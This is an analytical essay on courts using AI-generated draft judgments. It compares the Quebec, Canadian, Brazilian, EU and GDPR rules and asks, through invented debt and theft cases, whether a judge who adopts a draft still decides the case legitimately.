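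The claim that there is no standard of correctness seems overstated for many AI drafts. It fits questions of discretion, such as whether a borrower should get twelve or thirty months to pay, but it fits less well when a draft wrongly says that the borrower acknowledged the debt in a letter. Anyone can check the letter, and a court that adopts the draft without noticing the mistake has made an error whether or not anyone appeals. An inspector could count such errors without a theory of the right legal outcome.

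Article 14 can be read as stronger than its critics fear, but that reading is not guaranteed. If providers and courts adopt the minimal reading, a judge will have only the right to override the draft and a warning that she may fail to use that right.

### Quebec's line against machine-written reasons

In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec judgment cited case law that did not exist. The Superior Court had awarded more than $120 million in a commercial fraud dispute, according to National's *Where's the source for this?* The defendants have appealed, alleging that the judgment contains fake Supreme Court of Canada decisions. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI. The report still helped create a sense of urgency among judges as they worked on rules for the technology, according to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*.

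The chief judges of the province's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts signed joint guidelines on 31 August and published them on 4 September. The guidelines, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, state that judging is an exclusively human act. Judges must not use generative AI if the purpose or effect is to determine the outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or their relevance, or formulate the reasons for a decision. Under these rules, the draft in the debt claim would be improper even if the judge checked it carefully afterwards.

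The legal force of this line is less clear than its wording. Both the guidelines and the courts' press release, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), describe the guidelines as recommendations. The guidelines list the writing of reasons by AI as "not recommended", but the next paragraph forbids it. Judicial independence may explain the mixed wording, since a chief judge cannot simply order a colleague to write a judgment in a certain way. For a Quebec judge, the line is a strong professional norm but not a statutory ban.

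The guidelines ban AI reasons because the chief judges object to delegation itself, even when the text is accurate. The ban is not a direct response to the incident, since the guidelines' separate duty to look up every citation would deal with invented cases. The Superior Court had raised a related concern a few months earlier, when it annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on invented sources. *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (Blake, 2026) reports that the court saw a conflict between the rigid logic of AI and the exercise of discretion.

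Twenty-two volunteer judges of the Superior Court of Québec, about 11% of its bench, tested AI agents in their work between December 2025 and March 2026, according to the court's *Evaluation Report* (2026). Under the pilot's rules, the tools were to support judges, not automate legal reasoning.

Judges may use AI only for minor tasks, under strict conditions. They may have it correct or translate their own texts, except draft judgments. They may also use it to arrange facts they have already identified into a chronology, find information in a particular document, or produce a strictly descriptive summary. They must check every result against the source. The guidelines allow AI to be used for "descriptive selection", which reports who said or wrote what and in which order, but not for "normative selection", which determines what is relevant or credible.

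This distinction is useful but hard to apply to summaries. In the debt claim, "the defendant acknowledged the debt" is plainly an interpretation, while "the defendant wrote that he wished to see a statement of account" is a description. But every summary leaves something out. If this one omits the annex with the €900 fee, that selection settles what the judge will consider relevant, even if every sentence is descriptive.

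The clearest safeguard against anchoring is a checklist at the end, where the judge can confirm that she formed her own analysis before consulting the tool, did not use its output as a starting point for her reasons, and kept a record of her earlier thinking. That record would be evidence that she reached her own view first. However, the checklist is not binding, so a judge may ignore it.

*Des balises IA qui disent surtout quoi ne pas faire* (Vernier, 2026) quotes Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who agrees with the substance of the guidelines but complains that they list prohibitions without teaching judges to use AI safely. He would have required judges to be trained before using the tools. He also thinks that restricting AI to neutral summaries wastes its ability to spot inconsistencies. In the debt claim, for example, a judge who asked the software to compare the lender's account of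 the letter with the letter itself might have discovered the error.

The second edition of the Canadian Judicial Council's AI guidelines for federal judges, published on 20 October 2026, accepts part of his argument. Droit-inc's *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (2026) describes their three categories of use. Permitted uses include help with drafting and improving the form of a text the judge has written. The Council treats searching for inconsistencies in the evidence and identifying a range of sentences or damages as high-risk uses that require independent verification. AI may not settle questions of law or fact, assess credibility or exercise discretion. The guidelines cover the judges of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal, who therefore have two texts to consult.

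Whether a judge may use AI to examine evidence depends on which rules apply. In a South African case, a car buyer claimed that his bank had not credited his manual payments, which is close to the borrower's first argument in the debt claim. The judge asked ChatGPT to reconcile the buyer's records with the bank's ledger, checked the result, and found that the bank had credited the payments. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the judge disclosed all this in the judgment, while South Africa's policy on AI for judges was still a draft. CEPEJ would approve of the disclosure, and the judge's check seems to satisfy Brazil's requirement of human review. In Quebec, having ChatGPT reconcile the records would probably count as using it to interpret disputed facts, so the judge should not have done it.

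A ban on AI-written reasons has one practical advantage over a duty to review them, because a judge can more easily tell whether she asked a machine to write her analysis than whether she reviewed the machine's analysis well enough. Outsiders cannot tell as easily from the finished judgment whether a machine wrote the analysis, and the Canadian Judicial Council does not generally expect individual judges to disclose their use of AI. Without disclosure or a record of the drafting, compliance depends on the judge's honesty.

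### When a recommendation counts as a decision

All these texts assume that the judge makes the decision and the software only assists. The EU's Court of Justice refused to take a similar assumption at face value in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21).

SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of the data and calculation behind the score. The company gave the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects for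 them. If only the lender decided, SCHUFA's calculation would fall outside the article.

The Court held that the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with someone. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court was also worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender would usually be unable to explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would owe the applicant nothing under the rules on automated decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling as asking whether the automated step was decisive for the final decision, even if the responsible person had the formal and substantive power to decide otherwise.

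In the debt claim, the software generates the order that the borrower pay €4,800 without human involvement, and a judgment for that sum clearly has legal effects for him. The remaining question under the test would be whether the judge draws strongly on the draft. If she signs it without opening the letter, it is hard to identify anything else she relied on. If she reads the letter and the contract, forms a view and then corrects the draft, its influence may be small. In a decision-first workflow, she reaches the outcome before the draft exists, so at least the outcome does not draw on it.

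The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and a high rate of agreement would be a poor measure for courts. Two judges might each sign 95 out of 100 drafts unchanged. One reads every file and agrees with the drafts because they are right. The other reads only the drafts, and in each of the remaining five she changes a sentence she finds clumsy. Only the second judge draws strongly on the software, although both have the same rate of agreement. The test therefore has to concern what the judge did with the evidence, which outsiders will seldom know. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made a decision.

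The analogy also has legal limits. A lender that receives a score usually cannot inspect the data behind it, but a judge has the file and can check the draft against it. The gap in legal protection is also smaller, because the borrower receives written reasons and may be able to appeal. Article 22 of the GDPR allows exceptions, including automated decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so the lender could not have invoked the article if a mistaken draft had favoured the borrower.

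Article 22 would be difficult to enforce even where it applies. Data protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so the borrower would have to raise the breach on appeal or before whatever body his country has set up to hear such complaints. A breach would not necessarily make the judgment void, since national procedural law determines the grounds for setting it aside. Criminal courts fall under a separate directive with its own provision on automated decisions.

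Still, the ruling means that a court cannot show that a human made the decision merely by pointing to the judge's power to reject the draft. Laux and Ruschemeier also conclude that the AI Act's oversight rules concern how providers design a system and how deployers organise its use, while the SCHUFA test concerns the whole path to the decision. A court could therefore buy a compliant tool, train its judges about automation bias and still issue automated decisions if those judges sign whatever the tool produces.

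### The rules compared

| Instrument | Legal status | What it forbids | What it demands of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEPEJ guidelines | Final since December 2025; advisory | Binding outputs, compulsory use, delegated reasoning | Thorough review of all output before use |
| Chinese Supreme People's Court opinions | Issued in December 2022; court policy, not statute | AI decisions in place of a judge's | Judge treats output as a reference and remains responsible |
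| Brazil's Resolution 615/2025 | Binding; transition ended in July 2025 | Asking AI what to decide; rulings based on AI output alone | Human review before AI text enters a decision or draft |
| EU AI Act | Binding; duties for court tools apply from 2 December 2027 | No ban on drafts | Effective oversight by competent people who can stay aware of automation bias |
| Quebec joint guidelines | Published in September 2026; recommendations | AI that determines outcomes, interprets disputed facts or formulates reasons | Check of all permitted output against the source |
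| Canadian Judicial Council guidelines | Second edition, October 2026; guidance for federally appointed judges | AI that settles law or fact, assesses credibility or exercises discretion | Independent verification of high-risk uses |
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Binding, with exceptions | Solely automated decisions with legal or similar effects | A human decision that does not draw strongly on the output |

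## Does the power to reject a draft preserve democratic legitimacy?

Most of these rules protect the judge's power to reject a draft, and defenders of AI drafts often treat that power as settling the question of democratic legitimacy. The German government takes roughly this view. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*, the federal justice ministry told members of parliament that only judges hold judicial power, so a human must make the final decision in a dispute and personally answer for it. AI may only assist. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

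1. The law confers judicial power on particular people, whom the state has lawfully appointed.
2. A text without legal force exercises no public power.
3. A judge who is free to refuse the text, and who signs it, exercises that power herself.
4. A ruling that began as an AI draft is therefore as legitimate as one she wrote from scratch.

This argument does not depend on the quality of the software. If the argument is sound, it applies to a very bad draft as much as to a very good one, which is a reason to examine each step closely.

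### Where a judge's power comes from

German constitutional law has an unusually detailed account of what makes public power democratic. Under Article 20(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, all state authority derives from the people. The Federal Constitutional Court reads this as requiring an unbroken chain of legitimation from the people to everyone who exercises that authority.

For judges, the chain has a personal and a substantive part. The personal part is their appointment by ministers, in many cases together with a selection committee. Those ministers are accountable to a parliament that voters elect. The substantive part concerns judges' work in office. Article 97 makes judges independent and subject only to the law, so no minister may tell them how to decide a case. Voters' choices therefore reach their rulings mainly through statutes.

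Two other articles tie this power to particular people. Article 92 entrusts judicial power to judges, and Article 101 forbids the state to remove anyone from the jurisdiction of their lawful judge. According to the Bundestag research briefing *Geschäftsverteilung bei obersten Gerichtshöfen des Bundes und beim Bundesverfassungsgericht*, courts must therefore determine which judge is responsible for a case before the events behind it have happened. Otherwise someone could pick a judge to get the result they wanted.

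The position under the US Constitution is similar, though less theoretical. Article III vests the federal judicial power in the Supreme Court and in the lower courts that Congress creates. The president nominates their judges and the Senate confirms them. They serve "during good Behaviour", which in practice means for life, and Congress may not cut their pay. Article III does not cover state courts, so the judges in the Los Angeles pilot hold their power under California's constitution and are subject to election by the county's voters.

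Nobody has appointed a drafting tool under either system, so the first step of the argument is sound. But the defence covers only part of what legitimacy requires on the German account. The power to reject a draft protects the personal part of the chain of legitimacy by keeping an appointed person in charge, but it does not ensure that the judge's ruling follows the law that parliament made.

### How a draft can settle an outcome

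An unsigned draft has no legal force, but even one without mistakes can determine what happens to the borrower in the debt claim.

Suppose the borrower does owe the money. The software proposes twelve monthly instalments of €400 because an employee who configured it typed "twelve months" into its standing instructions. Thirty instalments of €160 would be equally lawful. The judge reads the whole file, checks every line of the draft, finds nothing wrong and signs it. Her colleagues do the same in 10,000 similar cases. Each judge was free to refuse, and no appeal court would find an error. Yet the employee, whom nobody appointed to set repayment policy, has in effect set it for 10,000 debtors.

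More careful checking would not solve the problem in this example. A judge can catch a false statement about a letter by reading the letter, but a lawful default contains no error for her to catch. She would have to ask herself what terms she would have chosen without the draft. Some judges will do this, and a judge who decides the terms before she sees a proposal avoids most of the difficulty.

There is reason to think that others won't. In the *Grundlagenpapier KI 2026* (2026), the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte) describe a "default effect", the tendency to keep an existing option even when changing it would take little work. They note that it also affects people who are sceptical of the system. If such an effect influences judges even moderately, the second step of the argument fails, because a text without legal force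 can still be the reason thousands of people pay €400 a month.

Several organisations make choices of this kind. In Los Angeles, the vendor builds on language models from three other companies, so four companies influence what a draft looks like before the court has made any decision. A court administration may then choose the templates, the types of case and whether drafts appear automatically. The court presidents warn that even small changes to a model can have large effects. A routine update could therefore alter the drafts in pending cases even though the law had stayed the same.

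If one law clerk prefers short repayment periods and another prefers long ones, their preferences partly cancel out across a court, whereas a bias in shared software skews every case in the same direction. Appeals may not correct this bias, because the same vendor could supply both a trial court and the court that hears its appeals, and the appeal judges might then miss an error for the same reason the first judge did.

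### Who controls the tool

The employee who typed "twelve months" might work for the justice ministry. Under Article 97, the minister could not write to judges and ask them to make debtors pay faster, but the ministry could achieve much of the same effect by configuring the drafting tool. The danger is greater in tax, asylum and criminal cases, because the state is a party to them and would help write the first draft of the ruling.

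The design of a drafting tool is therefore a question about the separation of powers as well as a technical one. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, a book chapter that is otherwise fairly optimistic about AI in courts, warns that shifting power from human intuition to advanced AI may threaten judicial independence, and the separation of powers with it. Popotas (2026), in *AI and Judicial Independence*, argues that neither the executive nor private vendors should control the tools on which judges rely. He also worries about control over the training data, because old rulings can contain prejudices and outdated solutions.

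In *Rowicz* (C-159/25), a Warsaw court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether judges remain independent when the executive controls the software that assigns cases to them. Popotas recounts that Advocate General Dean Spielmann, who advises the Court, concluded in March 2026 that EU law allows an automated system to assign cases at random without human intervention, provided that safeguards prevent arbitrary use and undue interference. Software that proposes a judge's ruling seems to need at least as many safeguards as software that selects the judge.

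It is less clear who should be in control instead. A court that buys a commercial product depends on the vendor. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network on AI, considers a separate state system preferable, but points out that the executive usually finances it. Germany's federal government already supports the states' court AI projects with money and technical help. This support does not prove interference, since ministries also pay for court buildings without anyone thinking they control the rulings. But unlike a building, an AI drafting system can suggest how a case should end.

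Letting each judge choose her own tool would spread the influence more widely but make treatment less equal. Popotas objects that identical cases could end differently because the judges use different products. He would give state authorities exclusive control over which tools courts use. This would reduce the inequality between judges but increase the power of whoever configures the one approved tool. He also includes ministries of justice among those authorities, which is hard to reconcile with his demand to keep the executive out.

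The German court presidents propose, more convincingly, that the judiciary set up its own bodies to supervise AI, because supervision by the executive would conflict with the separation of powers. They also want courts to have the complete technical documentation of their tools and to avoid depending on commercial providers, particularly those from outside the EU. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 report, which Popotas summarises. She holds that the judiciary must be responsible for adopting any innovation that could affect judicial decisions, and that the public should receive essential information about the systems that courts adopt.

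Judicial control of the tool also needs limits, because judges are supposed to be independent of one another as well as of ministers. A court president may not dictate a colleague's ruling, and she should not be able to do so indirectly by editing a template. The judges who use the tool would therefore have to share in supervising it, and someone would have to publish its standing instructions. In the debt claim, publication would at least let a debtors' lawyer find the twelve-month default and argue against it.

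### What a signature can and cannot confer

A signed judgment is valid whether or not the judge read the file. A borrower who loses in court cannot refuse to pay because he suspects the judge skimmed the file, and the legal system could hardly function if people could refuse on those grounds. In that sense, a judge's signature gives a text authority, whoever or whatever wrote it.

Legitimacy requires more than validity, and this follows from the defence's own starting point. The state selects judges for their training and character and binds them to the law so that they will use their knowledge and judgment on the cases before them. If a judge signs the draft without opening the borrower's letter, her selection has made no difference to the result. The personal part of the chain is intact because an appointed judge issued the ruling, but the substantive part has failed. Parliament gave creditors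 three years to sue, but nobody applied that rule to the facts, so the borrower must pay a claim that is out of time.

American federal law has dealt with a similar question about drafts by humans. Magistrate judges, who lack the life tenure that Article III guarantees district judges, may hear certain motions and recommend a ruling to a district judge. In *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement even where the district judge had not heard the witnesses in person. The Court relied only partly on the district judge's power to reject the recommendation. The statute also required the judge to decide afresh every point to which a party objected, and the judge could hear the witnesses again.

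An AI draft often lacks the second of these protections. The parties receive a magistrate judge's recommendation and can object to it, and the district judge must then look at the disputed point again. In the debt claim, nobody shows the borrower the draft before it becomes the judgment, so he has no chance to object that his letter did not acknowledge the debt.

Courts could copy this feature fairly easily. One division of California's Court of Appeal, in Riverside, already sends the parties a tentative opinion before they argue an appeal. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, describes justices there who discuss the tentative opinion as though someone outside the room had written it, probably because a research attorney did. He imagines a court that openly presents an AI draft in the same way and asks the lawyers to point out its errors. That would be better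 than a secret draft, although it would help least where a party has no lawyer.

The value of a judge's signature can't depend on her understanding the inner workings of a language model, because neither judges nor experts could trace a sentence through its many millions of numerical values. The presidents of the Oberlandesgerichte give the example of the German word *Bank*, which means both "bench" and "bank". If a model summarises an assault near a *Bank* in a park, nobody can extract from it exactly how it arrived at the meaning "bench". The judge's decision need not be opaque, however, since she can check the file to see where the assault took place.

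The judge does need to understand the draft and to have checked the letter, the contract and the rule on time limits that it relies on. Zoltán Turbék, an independent expert on AI regulation, goes further and says that the reasons for every decision must be the judge's own intellectual product. Democratic legitimacy probably does not require that much. If the draft applies the statute correctly and the judge has confirmed this, then a person appointed to apply the voters' law has applied it to the borrower, even if she didn't write the text.

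The third step of the argument is therefore true only of a judge who has checked the draft.

### Advisers, forms and guidelines

Defenders can reply that this standard would also condemn the courts' long-standing use of clerks' drafts and standard forms, whose authors nobody elected. This reply is strong, because if legitimacy required an appointed judge to originate every idea in a ruling, few courts would have issued a legitimate ruling in the past century.

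The reply is strongest for a central text with wide influence, such as the US federal sentencing guidelines, where AI drafts seem most troubling. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Booker* (2005), the guidelines have been advisory, so a judge must consider the recommended range but may impose a sentence outside it. One commission thus influences tens of thousands of sentences a year without binding any judge. A single non-binding source's influence on many rulings therefore cannot by itself make those rulings illegitimate.

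But the guidelines have features that most drafting tools lack. The president nominates the commission's voting members and the Senate confirms them. The commission publishes its text, invites comments on proposed changes and sends amendments to Congress, which can block them. A defendant whose recommended range is too harsh knows what the range is and who wrote it, whereas the borrower in the debt claim doesn't know that the software proposes twelve months by default or who chose that default. The comparison therefore supports central drafts in principle, but courts would have to add similar features to the drafting tools they use now.

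### Can a legislature authorise the drafts?

A legislature could supply some of those features. Ehrlich recalls that Horace Gray, the first Supreme Court justice to hire a law clerk, paid the clerk with his own money, and that Congress began to fund the post in 1886. One judge's private arrangement became an institution with a legal basis and a public budget. A parliament could do the same for AI drafts by passing a statute that names the permitted types of case, puts a judicial body in charge of the tool and requires the tool's instructions to be published.

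Such a statute would greatly strengthen the case for drafts, but legitimacy would then rest partly on the statute and no longer only on the judge's power to reject a draft. Many tools currently have a weaker basis, such as the Los Angeles court's contract with its vendor.

An ordinary German statute could not let software decide cases, because Article 92 of the Basic Law reserves judicial power for judges and overrides ordinary statutes. Even where a parliament can approve a drafting tool, its approval does not cover updates the vendor installs later. The parliament would have to require someone to test and approve important changes, much as amendments to the US sentencing guidelines are submitted to Congress.

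### Fidelity to the statute

One reply is that AI drafts might make rulings more democratic. If the voters' will reaches the courtroom mainly through statutes, a judge who misapplies a statute out of tiredness or prejudice frustrates that will as much as a bad draft does. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, reviews a large body of research in which judges, like other people, show cognitive and social biases, for example when they set bail or assess a witness. She is critical of AI in courts, so she has no motive to exaggerate this evidence. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* goes further and argues that AI that would make the treatment of citizens more equal already exists, although courts have not adopted it.

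Ehrlich defines fidelity as applying the law whether or not one likes the result, and he rates AI as excellent at it because AI has no temptation to depart from the law. If hurried judges overlooked an expired time limit in five of every hundred debt claims, and good drafts reduced this to one, four more borrowers in every hundred would receive the protection that parliament enacted for them. A theory of democratic legitimacy that counted this as a loss would be hard to defend.

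How much weight the power to reject a draft deserves depends partly on one's view of judges. *Democratic legitimacy of AI in judicial decision-making*, by Vidaki and Papakonstantinou, contrasts the view that judicial authority is an undemocratic imposition on people's political rights with the view that it safeguards fundamental rights with a democratic society's consent. Someone who holds the first view may welcome any tool that leaves judges less room for their personal preferences. Someone who holds the second will care more about whether courts remain impartial, public and reasoned when they use the tool.

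Both should be careful not to equate consistency with fidelity to the statute. A model trained on old rulings may reproduce past practice instead of applying the current statute. If parliament extended the time limit from three years to five, a tool that still relied on earlier judgments could consistently but wrongly dismiss claims for some time. Retrieving the current statute reduces that risk. On repayment terms, where the judge has discretion, consistency only means that everyone receives the same default.

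Accuracy also does not satisfy every democratic requirement. Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy. The problem of publicity in public authority* that it is not enough for machine learning to make public authority more efficient and accurate. As their title indicates, they are concerned with publicity, roughly the idea that people should be able to know the grounds on which the state uses power over them. A court judgment partly meets this requirement by giving reasons. In the case of the twelve instalments, though, the judgment might cite the borrower's income and the lender's interests when the actual explanation is a line in the software's instructions.

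The replies show that AI drafts can be compatible with democratic legitimacy and may even serve it in routine cases. But the replies rely on legal accuracy, public authorship and legislative approval, none of which follows from the judge's power to reject a draft. Based on that power alone, the four-step argument establishes little more than that the right person issued the ruling.

### What the public accepts

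So far "legitimacy" has meant whether a court is entitled to the power it uses. Psychologists usually study perceived legitimacy, which is whether people believe it is entitled to that power. The two can differ, since the public may like a corrupt court or lose trust in a fair one after a single unpopular ruling.

Perceived legitimacy depends heavily on procedure. Peluso Lopes describes laboratory studies in which the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared adversarial proceedings, where the parties control the evidence and arguments, with inquisitorial ones. Participants considered the outcomes of adversarial proceedings fairer, whether or not the outcome favoured them. Tom Tyler later found that people look for four things: a chance to present their side, an authority with honest motives, respectful treatment, and neutrality. An AI draft might make the process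 seem more neutral to some people, but it could easily damage the belief that the judge listened, especially if she had a proposed ruling before the hearing began.

Research on AI in courts mostly suggests that people prefer human judges. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies on public attitudes, reports a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng that compared how risky, permissible and socially acceptable people found AI-based judicial decisions and decisions by human judges. Participants were generally averse to the AI decisions, although social approval was slightly higher in cases that depended on fairness. Members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI decisions more than the majority did. This may be because people who expect worse treatment from human judges see less to lose, but the result does not establish this.

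Kim and Peng studied AI as the decision-maker, so their finding is only indirect evidence about drafts that a judge may reject. A study summarised in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) is more relevant. It found that people trusted judges who relied purely on their own expertise more than judges who used AI assistance, and it also looked at differences by race and ethnicity. Keeping a human in charge evidently did not remove all of the public's doubts, but "AI assistance" covers many uses, and people may react differently to a full draft ruling than to a research tool.

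Older polling suggests that the public is more divided than hostile. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, also reported in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, 42% of Americans found it acceptable to use automated risk scores for people up for parole, and 56% found it unacceptable. The survey was conducted years before language models could draft a ruling, and opinions may have changed a good deal since.

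These findings give courts an incentive to disclose as little as possible about their use of AI, because people may trust a judge less once they know that she used it. The Los Angeles policy, under which a judge need not mention a draft that she has edited, could therefore help maintain public confidence. But litigants who don't know about a draft have not accepted its use, and their confidence in the court is not evidence that they would.

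## Does a judge who adopts a draft still decide the individual case?

A litigant may care less about who configured the software than about whether the judge thought about his case. Her lawful appointment gives her the authority to rule on it, but does not show that she made up her own mind. A judge decides an individual case if she considers its facts, makes an actual choice within the range the law allows, and accepts the reasons her judgment gives. No court has adopted this as a legal test, but it helps explain Brazil's requirement that a judgment be substantively human.

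### What deciding a case involves

In another invented case, a bookkeeper has pleaded guilty to taking €30,000 from her employer over two years. The law allows a prison sentence of 12 to 36 months. The AI draft proposes 24 months, based on the sum, the breach of trust and the length of time. The draft does not mention a letter in the file in which the employer confirms that the bookkeeper confessed before anyone had noticed the loss.

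Attending to the facts of a case cannot require a judge to read every page. *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, reports on three focus groups held in 2025 with twelve UK judges, including five Supreme Court justices. All twelve agreed that some cases come with an impossible amount to read. But the judge needs to know the facts that could change the sentence. If she doesn't know that the defendant confessed, for example, she is basing the sentence on a slightly inaccurate picture of the defendant.

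The judge actually chooses if she treats more than one sentence as open and settles on one because of something about this defendant. She may well settle on 24 months, as long as she would have written 18 if 18 had seemed right to her. Some judges doubt that this kind of choice is worth protecting. One focus group participant thought that human involvement in most minor sentencing decisions does harm, because it lets slightly subjective preferences affect the result. That is a fair criticism of judges who differ for no good reason. Yet if a legislature wanted everyone who commits an offence to serve 24 months, it could fix that sentence. A range of 12 to 36 months makes sense only if someone considers where each defendant belongs in it.

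A judge holds the reasons in her judgment if they persuade her. A simple way to test this is to take one away. Suppose it emerged that the bookkeeper had no position of trust, because a manager approved every payment. If the judge would leave the sentence at 24 months without reconsidering it, she did not rely on the breach of trust when she set it.

A judge can meet one of these requirements and fail another. She might read the whole file carefully and then impose 24 months because that number is already in the draft. Or she might choose 12 months because the bookkeeper reminds her of a friend, and use the software to generate reasons that cite the early confession instead.

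### Four ways of working with a draft

If the judge decides the case before the software drafts the judgment, the choice of sentence is her own. She finds the employer's letter, settles on 18 months, and instructs the software to give the early confession as the reason. But a language model asked for a complete judgment may also write that the defendant showed remorse in court and has good prospects of finding work. If the judge never considered those prospects, the draft contains a reason she does not hold. She can think about it and adopt it, or strike it out. If she leaves it in because it sounds right, the judgment explains her decision partly by a reason that was not hers, and an appeal court may later give weight to that reason.

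A judge who reads the file before the draft has attended to the facts. Whether she makes her own choice depends on how close she was to a decision when she opened the draft. If she had settled on a sentence of about 18 months and the draft proposes 24, she will notice the difference and want to know why. If she had only an impression that the case was rather sad, she may take the number from the draft, and anchoring may keep her near it.

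Reading only the draft is much harder to defend. The judge can still change 24 months to 20, but she chooses among facts that the software selected and accepts its reasons on trust. A judge who presided over a trial may remember the employer's evidence well enough to notice that the draft omits it, but in a case decided on paper she has nothing to compare the draft with. Even if the draft is complete and 24 months is the right sentence, the judge has only approved a description of the case, and the bookkeeper can still complain that nobody considered her.

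A court could also give the judge two drafts with opposite outcomes, here one for 12 months and one for 36, each with the best available reasons. No court appears to do this routinely, though Schlegel's habit of asking the software for the strongest argument on each side comes close. The judge cannot sign both drafts, so she has to choose. A draft supporting 12 months would probably mention the confession, which would lead her to read the letter. But if the search step missed the letter, both drafts will omit it. The judge may also be tempted to compromise on 24 months only because it is halfway between the two proposed sentences.

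Two drafts should work better on a question with no middle answer, such as whether the borrower's letter in the debt claim acknowledged his debt. When both parties have lawyers, the judge already has their opposing briefs, so the drafts may add little. They could be more useful when one party has no lawyer and nobody has argued that side.

### Does writing the reasons test the decision?

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial, requires judges to give reasons. Hendrickx (2024), in *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation*, distinguishes a formal duty, which requires a judgment to contain reasons whether or not they are correct, from a substantial duty, which requires the judge to justify the result more thoroughly. Brazil and Mexico impose the substantial duty, while the European Court of Human Rights applies the formal one.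 A judge must answer the arguments that could affect the outcome, but not every argument in detail. She breaches the duty if she does not address crucial evidence or gives reasons that plainly contradict each other. In some circumstances she may simply endorse the lower court's reasons.

An AI draft can easily satisfy the formal duty. The draft in the bookkeeper's case contains reasons, and if her lawyer relied on the confession, one more sentence would address it. A substantial duty requires a better text, but the bookkeeper and the appeal court cannot tell from even an excellent text whether the judge holds the reasons in it, because the words are the same either way.

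The better argument for judges writing their own reasons is that doing so can help them find problems with their decisions. Suppose a judge leans towards 24 months and starts to explain why. She has no difficulty with the sum or the breach of trust, but everything she can honestly write about the confession supports a lower figure. If she had been given a finished draft, she might never have tried to defend the figure herself, and so might have missed the problem.

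Several judges describe their work in this way. One told Solovey and colleagues that a critical part of writing "the clever bit of a judgement" is thinking the result through "in a human way". Another said that a judge must notice when logic leads to a result that looks wrong. Most of the Supreme Court justices in the groups write their judgments themselves. One uses an assistant for research and chronologies, but then personally goes to the cases and documents. Schlegel told the ABA Journal that people want "a human being struggling through the difficulties of a case".

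Other judges in the same focus groups would gladly give up some of the struggle. One complained that English judgments are too long because three-quarters of the text sets out the facts, the statute and the arguments, and wanted AI to write all of that so that the judge need only add the decision. Another was certain that AI could save a tenth of the judge's time by summarising the paperwork and suggesting the right answer. A sample of twelve judges is too small to show which attitude is more common, but their views differed partly by the kind of court. On appeal, lower courts have usually settled the facts, and one participant called setting them out again "extremely tedious". First-instance judges see finding the facts as central to the job and would not delegate it. The bookkeeper's case supports them, because the account of the facts is the part of the judgment that would include or omit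 the confession.

The opposing view is that a reason should be judged by its content, regardless of who wrote it. If an early confession justifies a shorter sentence, it does so whether a judge, a clerk or a language model drafted the explanation, and the defendant can challenge a bad reason on appeal in any case. Appeal courts provide the best evidence for this view. On a panel of three, one judge often writes the opinion and the other two join it, but all three are considered to have decided the case.

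This seems right about authorship, but judges who join an opinion have normally studied the briefs, heard the lawyers and discussed the case with the colleague who wrote it, so they have tested the result in other ways. Writing is not a very reliable test, since a judge can produce fluent reasons for a decision that she reached out of prejudice. Writing also takes time that she might have spent on the file. Hendrickx accepts that judges who save time on summaries could spend more time justifying their decisions.

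A ready-made text therefore does the most damage when no other test of the judge's reasoning replaces writing. A judge could get much of the benefit of writing by noting the sentence she would impose and two or three reasons for it before she opens a draft. Hendrickx suggests that the judge instead give the software her own reasoning to criticise, using it as a "virtual sparring partner". Colin Birss, a judge of the Court of Appeal in England, does something similar. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) reports that he finishes a judgment, uploads it to the judiciary's secure chatbot and asks it to look for inconsistencies. The software is not always correct, but it often finds passages that he can make clearer.

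At the other extreme, the judge copies the output wholesale, which Hendrickx treats as the most pronounced way AI can erode a court's legitimacy. She worries that software draws on statistical patterns across groups and that judges who rely on it will overlook what is particular to a case. She also reports an argument that people tend to govern their own conduct by the reasons they give. If the judge tells the bookkeeper that an early confession takes six months off the sentence, the judge will probably feel bound to treat the next defendant who confesses the same way, but she is unlikely to feel bound by a line in a draft that she barely took in.

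### What American law says about human drafters

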